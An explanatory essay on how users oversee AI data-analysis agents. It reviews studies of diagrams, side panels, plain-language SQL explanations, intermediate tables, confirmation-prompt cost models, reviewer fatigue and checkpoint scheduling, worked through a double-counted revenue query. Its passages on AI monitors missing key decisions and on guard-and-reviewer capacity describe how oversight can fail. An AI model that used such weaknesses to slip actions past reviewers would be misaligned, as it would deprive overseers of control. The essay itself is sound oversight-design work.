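An agent that works for several minutes gives the user a chance to intervene, but its code is hard to follow. WaitGPT, a prototype by Xie and colleagues (2024), converts the code into a diagram while the model is still writing it. The user can inspect and change each operation on a table, such as loading, filtering or combining, as a separate element. In a user study with twelve participants, the diagram helped them monitor the analysis and detect errors. It also made them more confident in the results, which is a benefit only if the results are correct.

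A user who understands tables but not code would see in such a diagram that the agent combines orders with shipments before it adds anything up. The double counting would be fairly easy to notice if the diagram showed that two orders went into that step and three rows came out. If it showed only arrows between boxes labelled "orders", "shipments" and "sum", it would look the same as the diagram for a correct analysis.

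The October query finishes too quickly for anyone to watch. Longer analyses create a different difficulty, which Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* by interviewing 12 daily users of agents. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch wrong turns. This occasionally worked, as when one of them stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder, but they mostly found the agent's work log illegible. Eleven said they switched to another work task during the wait, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media. One participant, who had no technical background, said of the agent, "I basically trust it."

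Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat panel next to the main one. It receives the whole conversation and the agent's log, and lists decisions the agent made that the user never specified, along with ideas to explore next. Nothing from the panel reaches the main conversation unless the user sends it there, so the user can ask questions and think aloud without disturbing the agent or causing an unwanted change.

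Sixteen people tried making a web application and a video with and without Sidecar. They spent less time away from the task during waits and felt more involved in the work when they used it. It also helped them notice gaps in their own instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. However, Sidecar also increased their mental workload, because they had to interpret the suggestions and work out how they related to the main conversation. This was hardest when a suggestion concerned something several steps ahead.

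A web page or video is easier to judge by eye than a revenue figure, so the panel might matter more in a data tool. During a long analysis of October sales, it could show the message, "The agent added each order's full amount once per shipment." That is an unspecified decision, and a careful reader could object to it. But another AI model has to pick it out from the agent's other decisions, and AI monitors often fail to identify the one that matters. If the panel listed the choice of chart colours and the handling of time zones but not the repeated order amounts, the user could feel well informed about an analysis that was still wrong.

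Users would spend some of the time they give to a panel waiting anyway. However, the interviewees didn't want to fill every pause, and they strongly preferred help they could ignore. Such help is fine for stray ideas but poorly suited to warning users about a total that is two-thirds too high. A tool could keep optional suggestions in the panel and attach serious doubts to the answer itself, where the user has to look.

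### How analysts check a result

Gu and colleagues (2024) observed 22 analysts checking finished analyses written by an AI assistant. The study's prototype supplied a plain-language explanation, the code, charts, and data tables that participants could sort and filter. Sometimes the analysts followed the procedure, reading the explanation or code to find out what the AI had done. At other times they looked at the data to see whether the values made sense. They often moved between the two, for instance by using a table to confirm what they thought a line of code did.

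Analysts can find different mistakes with each approach. Reading the October query's procedure can reveal that it filters on the wrong date column, even if the total looks reasonable. A reader who thinks the join is fine may still see in the data that order 1 appears twice. An interface that offers only an explanation or only a table leaves out part of what these analysts used.

The study was small, qualitative and based on the AI assistants of its time, so it describes how people check but doesn't measure how well they do it. *Looks Fine to Me* provides some of that measurement for code. Every participant could run any test they liked, but only about half of the attempts produced evidence that exposed the defect, which suggests that having the materials for checking isn't enough.

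### Explanations of the SQL

A plain-language explanation lets people who can't read SQL follow the procedure. Much depends on how literally it describes the query. Compare two explanations of the same faulty code:

- "This query calculates total revenue from orders shipped in October."
- "For every October shipment, this query finds the matching order and adds that order's full amount to the total."

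The first explanation repeats what the user asked for and would fit the correct query just as well. The second describes what the code does, so a reader who remembers that some orders have several shipments can find the error. AI models tend to produce the first kind when asked for a summary, because it is shorter and the user's question is in the conversation. A tool can avoid this by giving the model only the SQL to explain, not the question. It can also use fixed rules to turn each clause into a sentence, which produces stiff prose but can't leave out a join.

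SQLucid, a prototype by Tian and colleagues (2024), explains a query in numbered, plain-English steps. It shows the intermediate result for each step and highlights which words in the question correspond to which parts of the explanation. The user can correct a step in English, and the tool then changes the SQL. With the October query, the user could edit "for every October shipment" to "for every order with an October shipment".

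There is some evidence that editable explanations work. In an experiment that Ipeirotis and Zheng review, people completed far more tasks with them than with MISP's questions. This shows that people can repair queries when given an explanation, but not that they would read one after receiving a plausible answer they hadn't thought to doubt.

Explanations take longer to read than a figure, especially when the query is complex. The October query needs two sentences, but a query with six joins and several nested parts might need 20, and the important one could be the fourteenth. Fuller permission prompts also took longer to read in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Explanations might save some of that time by putting unusual steps first, such as the step in the shop's query where one order becomes two rows.

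### Intermediate tables

Intermediate tables support the other approach that Gu and colleagues observed, looking at the data. Instead of showing only the final £250, the tool reports what the data looked like after each step:

| After this step | Rows | Total of the amount column |
|---|---|---|
| Read the orders table | 2 | £150 |
| Match orders to shipments | 3 | £250 |
| Keep October shipments | 3 | £250 |

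The total rises by £100 when the query matches orders to shipments. Looking up when an order shipped can't change how much the shop earned, so a reader can locate the error without understanding how a join works. A tool could also flag such rises automatically.

This comparison can fail. Suppose the shop has a third order, also worth £100, that hasn't shipped yet. The orders table then has three rows and totals £250. Matching orders to shipments drops order 3 and duplicates order 1, which still leaves three rows and £250, so neither column of the comparison changes even though the result is as wrong as before. A better display would add a column for the number of different orders. That number would fall from three to two while the number of rows stayed at three, showing that one order has disappeared and another appears more than once.

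Choosing what to count is therefore the same problem the programmers faced with refunds. A row count is a generic check and, like their checks, it can pass when the query is wrong. Comparing the number of rows with the number of different orders checks for a particular mistake. Somebody has to think of that test only once, and then the software can run it on every query that joins two tables before adding up a column.

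The tool has to run extra queries to fill in these tables, because a database normally returns only the final result. The extra queries take a fraction of a second on the shop's data. On a large company's data, counting rows at each step of a long query could take as long as running the query, so the tool might have to estimate the counts from a sample.

### From a figure to its source rows

The most direct evidence for a total is the list of rows that went into it. Some business reports let a user click on a number to see the records behind it. For the October answer, clicking on £250 would show order 1 with its shipment of 3 October, order 1 again with its shipment of 17 October, and order 2. A user who knows that the shop sold order 1 only once could see that it was counted twice, without understanding the query.

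With thousands of rows, the duplicates are much harder to spot. Suppose one order in thirty ships in two parts and the tool displays the first 20 rows, sorted by order number. A repeated order will be on the screen if any of the first 19 orders was split, and the chance of that is 1 − (29/30)¹⁹, or about 47%. The user still has to notice it. If the tool sorts by shipping date, an order's two rows may be hundreds of lines apart, and the user will almost certainly miss them.

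The tool can improve the odds by listing the rows that are most likely to be wrong. This query finds every order that the October total counts more than once:

```sql
SELECT order_id, COUNT(*) AS times_counted
FROM shipments
WHERE shipped_on BETWEEN '2026-10-01' AND '2026-10-31'
GROUP BY order_id
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

In the shop's database, the query returns one row, for order 1, which is counted twice. A link labelled "1 order counted more than once" is shorter than an explanation and takes the user straight to the evidence.

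Source rows include only what the query kept, so they wouldn't show an order that a filter had wrongly excluded. To catch that error, the tool would need a second list of rows that nearly qualified. Source rows also wouldn't help with an order that ships across two months. They would show its full amount in October, which is one of two defensible answers, and an analyst who had already accepted the agent's reasons for that choice would find nothing in the rows to change their mind.

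## Calculating when a confirmation is worth its cost

Source rows, explanations and permission prompts take time to read, and the user gains nothing from reading them when the statement is correct and harmless. A tool that never asks saves that time but runs every mistaken statement. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives designers a way to weigh the time against the mistakes by comparing the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing.

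### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, used the comparison in LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

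The method gives each choice two values between 0 and 1, one for when the user wants the action and one for when they don't. Here are some invented values for an agent that isn't sure whether the shop's user wants it to delete the shipment for order 2:

| Choice | User wants the deletion | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the deletion, deleting has an expected value of p and doing nothing has an expected value of 1 − 0.4p. Asking has an expected value of 0.98 whatever p is. The agent should therefore do nothing if p is below 5%, delete if it is above 98%, and ask in between.

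These thresholds depend on the situation. If the agent works inside a transaction, an unwanted deletion is easy to reverse and might be worth 0.9 instead of 0. The agent can then delete without asking once p passes 80%. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task.

The 0.98 is also correct only if the user reads the question and answers it correctly. If users stop only 13.6% of unwanted deletions, as in Anthropic's experiment with coding testers, the value of asking when the user doesn't want the deletion falls to about 0.13. If the other values in the table stay the same, asking is then the best choice only when the probability that the user wants the deletion is between about 70% and 87%.

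### A rule for one statement

In a data tool, the user has usually requested something, so the practical choice is between running the statement and asking first. The calculation needs six quantities:

- **q**: the chance that the statement is wrong
- **L**: the loss if a wrong statement runs
- **d**: the catch rate
- **c**: the cost of asking
- **f**: the chance that the user rejects a good statement
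- **B**: the cost of rejecting a good statement

Without a prompt, the expected loss is q × L. With a prompt, the user always pays c. A wrong statement still gets through with probability q × (1 − d), and the user rejects a good one with probability (1 − q) × f. Asking is cheaper when:

q × L > c + q × (1 − d) × L + (1 − q) × f × B

Subtracting the losses that would get past the reviewer from both sides leaves the rule:

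q × d × L > c + (1 − q) × f × B

The left side is the loss the prompt prevents on average, and the right side is the prompt's cost. Suppose 1% of statements are wrong, asking costs £0.50, and users never reject a good statement.

| Loss if a wrong statement runs | Catch rate | Average loss prevented | Worth £0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | 100% | £2.00 | Yes |
| £200 | 13.6% | £0.27 | No |
| £500 | 13.6% | £0.68 | Yes |
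| £500 | 5% | £0.25 | No |

If the reviewer catches every bad action, a prompt is worthwhile for any potential loss above £50. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the threshold rises to about £368. It rises to £1,000 at 5%, which is roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. A designer who assumes that users read every prompt will ask for confirmation far too often.

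Wrong refusals can make a prompt cost more than it saves. In Yan's simulated day, people who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the overreach but also refused 5.9% of the actions their tasks required. At those rates, with a £200 loss at stake, a prompt prevents £1.19 of loss on average. If refusing a good statement costs £5, the prompt costs £0.79 in total and is worth showing. If it costs £20, perhaps because a customer's order misses the day's delivery, the total rises to £1.67 and the shop would do better not to ask.

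The rule compares asking only with not asking, so a confirmation prompt can pass it and still be poor protection. A statement with a 0.1% chance of destroying data worth £50,000 carries an expected loss of £50. Asking costs £0.50 and, even at a 13.6% catch rate, prevents £6.80 of that loss, so it passes. But £43.20 of expected loss remains, and a £5 backup that made the data fully recoverable would remove nearly all of it.

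The value of a confirmation also depends on what other checks are in place. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only six of the 1,053 commands that the classifier would have missed. If a tool already has such a classifier and 1% of statements are wrong, adding a £0.50 prompt is worthwhile only for losses above roughly £8,800, though six cases are too few to set that threshold precisely.

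### Putting a price on an interruption

These results depend heavily on the £0.50 figure, which pays for one minute of someone's time at £30 an hour. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt, which would cost 7p at the same rate. At 7p, asking about a £200 loss is justified even if the reviewer has a 13.6% catch rate. Using £0.50 is reasonable only if the interruption costs more than the reading time, for instance because the user loses their train of thought.

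In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible put a price on that disruption by asking people how much they would pay to avoid it. A user might pay 90p to avoid a prompt during concentrated work and 10p at a quiet moment. If the tool assigns equal probability to the two states, the expected cost of a prompt is 50p.

The software estimated a person's state from computer activity, the calendar, a camera and a microphone. It correctly classified the cost of interruption as low, medium or high 73% of the time for one person and 64% for another. Always guessing the most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. Accuracy fell to 28% and 32% when each person's model was applied to the other, so a tool would probably have to learn the cost separately for each user.

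The effort of answering also depends on the question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) assigns one unit to each question an agent asks, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to another if it isn't worth asking. Asking a customer to confirm their only order scores badly because the agent could look it up. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, their judgement of which took more effort agreed with this score 75% of the time.

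Zhang and colleagues then limited eight models to one, two or three questions per task in simulated customer service. The limits cut the attention cost by 36–73%, and the models kept 86–94% of the task score they had earned without a limit. On average across the three limits, the score fell from 49.4 to 44.7 and the attention cost fell from 29.5 to 13.7, both on 100-point scales. A user would prefer the limits if saving one point of attention cost was worth more to them than about 0.3 points of task score. The limits applied only to optional questions, not to confirmations that company policy required, so the study can't show how many approval prompts a data tool should have.

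### Whether the answer would change anything

A user can stop a statement by rejecting it, or improve it by answering a question about its meaning. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate the value of such a question in *Value of Information*. The agent estimates how well its best action would turn out if it acted now. It then estimates how well its best action would turn out after each possible answer, and averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is. The question's value is this average minus the first estimate, and the agent asks only if that value exceeds the cost of asking.

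An order ships partly in October and partly in November. The agent is 80% sure that the shop counts the whole order in October, and a wrong figure would cost £10, so going ahead without asking loses £2 on average. A correct answer would remove that loss, so asking is worthwhile if it costs less than £2. But if no order ships across the two months, both definitions give the same revenue, and asking is worth nothing even though the agent is just as unsure of the definition.

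The agent can run a SELECT to find out whether such an order exists, without asking the user. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of search among the agent's choices, along with asking, acting reversibly and acting irreversibly. It scores each choice by its chance of success, minus penalties for interaction and for the risk of an irreversible action without the required authorisation.

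To train a model to predict these scores, Liu and colleagues copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted choice once at each point, so some of the training scores may reflect luck. With the resulting controller, a small agent's overall score on the ToolSandbox benchmark rose by up to 0.0575.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a separate cost for privacy and treats authorisation as a requirement rather than another cost to weigh. An agent that doesn't know whether it is authorised may ask for authorisation but may not carry out the external action, even if the calculation favours it. A database company could apply the same requirement to dropping a production table.

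In Dong's method, the language model estimates the probability of each possible meaning, so a possibility it leaves out, such as an order with two shipments, never leads to a question. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions, but those tests covered games, diagnosis, flights and shopping, not database queries.

### How extra prompts weaken the others

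The rule for one statement uses a fixed catch rate, but the rate may fall as the number of prompts rises. Suppose an agent proposes 20 write statements in a session, each with a 1% chance of causing a £500 loss. At the 17% catch rate that Anthropic's testers achieved early in a session, each prompt prevents an average of £0.85 in losses and costs £0.50, so the 20 prompts produce an expected net saving of £7.

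Suppose the tool also prompts for 60 harmless reads before the writes. The write prompts then come after the fiftieth prompt, when the catch rate is about 5%. Each one prevents only £0.25 of loss, so the 20 write prompts lose £5 instead of gaining £7. The read prompts cost £30 directly and another £12 by making the write prompts less effective, for a total of £0.70 each. This assumes that fatigue explains the whole fall in the catch rate.

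*The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) describes this effect as a negative externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. An unnecessary warning from one program uses attention that the user may need for a more important warning from another. The paper discusses a tax on the use of attention as one remedy. A single data tool could do something similar by adding £0.70 to the cost of each optional prompt in its own calculation.

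*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. The test set had 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, and an automated guard selected which ones to send to the reviewer.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard sent everything |
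|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was worse in all three cases. But that result follows from the assumed fatigue, and nobody has measured how many prompts a real user of a data tool can handle. The guard was also poor at separating safe actions from dangerous ones, and a better guard could send fewer prompts. A tool that can show only a limited number of prompts should start with the statements that have the highest q × L, and stop before an extra prompt weakens the others by more than it helps.

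### Where to check a sequence of steps

Many analyses take several steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, people usually went through the same cycle:

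1. **Confirm.** They looked at the result to see whether it was right.
2. **Diagnose.** If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redo.** They waited while the agent repeated that step and the ones after it.

Zhou and colleagues turned the cycle into a formula for total time. Let i be the last step the user has verified and j the next step at which the tool asks them to check. T[i,j] is the expected time from i to the end of the task:

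```text
T[i,j] = time to confirm step j
       + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × V[j]
       + the sum, for each m from i+1 to j, of
           P(first error is at step m) ×
           (time to diagnose steps i+1 to m
            + time to correct step m
            + time to redo steps m to j
            + V[m−1])
```

V[i] is the smallest value of T[i,j] over all next checks, and it is zero once the user has verified the last step. V[m−1] appears because the user knows only that the steps before the error were right, and the repeated steps could fail again. A program finds the fastest schedule by working backwards from the end of the task. It can ignore correction time because the user has to correct every error wherever the checks fall.

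In a two-step analysis short enough to calculate by hand, the agent lists the October orders, then adds up their amounts. Each step is right 80% of the time. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one minute, and the calculation leaves out correction time.

Once the user has verified the first step, checking the second takes one minute. There is a 20% chance of an error, in which case the user spends two minutes diagnosing it and redoing the step, then has to check again. The expected time R for the second step is therefore R = 1 + 0.2 × (2 + R), which gives R = 1.75 minutes. The first step has the same expected time, so a user who checks after each step spends an average of 3.50 minutes in total.

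A user who checks only at the end has three possible outcomes:

- Both steps are right (64%), and the task is finished.
- The first step is wrong (20%). The user diagnoses one step, waits for the agent to redo two, and checks the whole task again.
- Only the second step is wrong (16%). The user diagnoses two steps, waits for the agent to redo one, and still has R to go.

If E is the expected time, E = 1 + 0.2 × (3 + E) + 0.16 × (3 + 1.75), which gives 2.95 minutes. Here checking only at the end is faster. At 50% accuracy, the order reverses:

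| Accuracy of each step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.95 minutes | 3.50 minutes |
| 50% | 8.50 minutes | 8.00 minutes |

The two options take equal time at about 62% accuracy. These totals assume that the user keeps the same habit after an error. Under Zhou's formula, the user can switch to the faster schedule after an error, which reduces the slower option's time to 3.39 minutes at 80% accuracy and 8.25 minutes at 50%. The faster option's time stays the same.

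In a 16-step simulation, the fastest schedule had a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, but only one check at the end when accuracy was 99%. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them. For a data tool, that could mean a check after a complicated join and none after a simple filter.

### Testing the schedule with 48 people

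Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every task once with each schedule. With intermediate checks, the average time fell 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 people (81%) preferred that schedule.

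Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent made an early mistake and by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. People spent more time confirming, but less time diagnosing errors and waiting for the agent to redo work.

Every task in the timing comparison contained an error. Each person also did one error-free task, mainly so that they wouldn't expect an error every time. At the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of real tasks would have no error, and the intermediate checks would only add time to those. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore be smaller than 13.54%, and it would shrink further as agents improved.

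Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the total time in the experiment. Redoing a step took 10 or 20 seconds, whereas the October query runs almost instantly. Because short queries leave so little work to repeat, their fastest schedule would have fewer intermediate checks.

The model also assumes that users recognise every error they check for. The errors in the experiment were fairly visible, such as an agent picking up a tomato instead of an onion. Even in the earlier study with eight people, users missed an existing error in five of the 40 trials. Silent errors are even harder to recognise, as shown by the programmers who missed most of the planted defects. Users who overlook a mistake also finish sooner, because they spend no time diagnosing it or repeating steps. If completion time is the only measure of a tool's confirmation schedule, missed errors could make the schedule look more efficient.

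The same problem affects the accuracy estimates. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with benchmark results, then raising the estimate after each success and lowering it after each failure. If users keep accepting the double-counted revenue, the tool will record a series of successes and prompt users for fewer checks.

The model also leaves out irreversible harm. In the model, the user checks each step after it has run, which is too late for a DELETE that nobody can undo. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. A data tool could use their schedule for reads and reversible changes, and apply the single-statement rule before any write that might be permanent.

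For a query like the October one, better evidence can make a prompt worthwhile. As an example with invented percentages, if 5% of revenue queries are wrong, a wrong figure costs £100, and a user who sees only the SQL catches 5% of the mistakes, then prompting on every query prevents an average of £0.25 of loss per prompt and costs £0.50. If the tool instead asks only when it finds an order counted more than once, perhaps 60% of the flagged queries are wrong. A user who sees the duplicate might catch 80% of those, so each prompt prevents an average of £48 of loss for the same £0.50. The gain comes from asking about fewer queries and showing the user what to look for.
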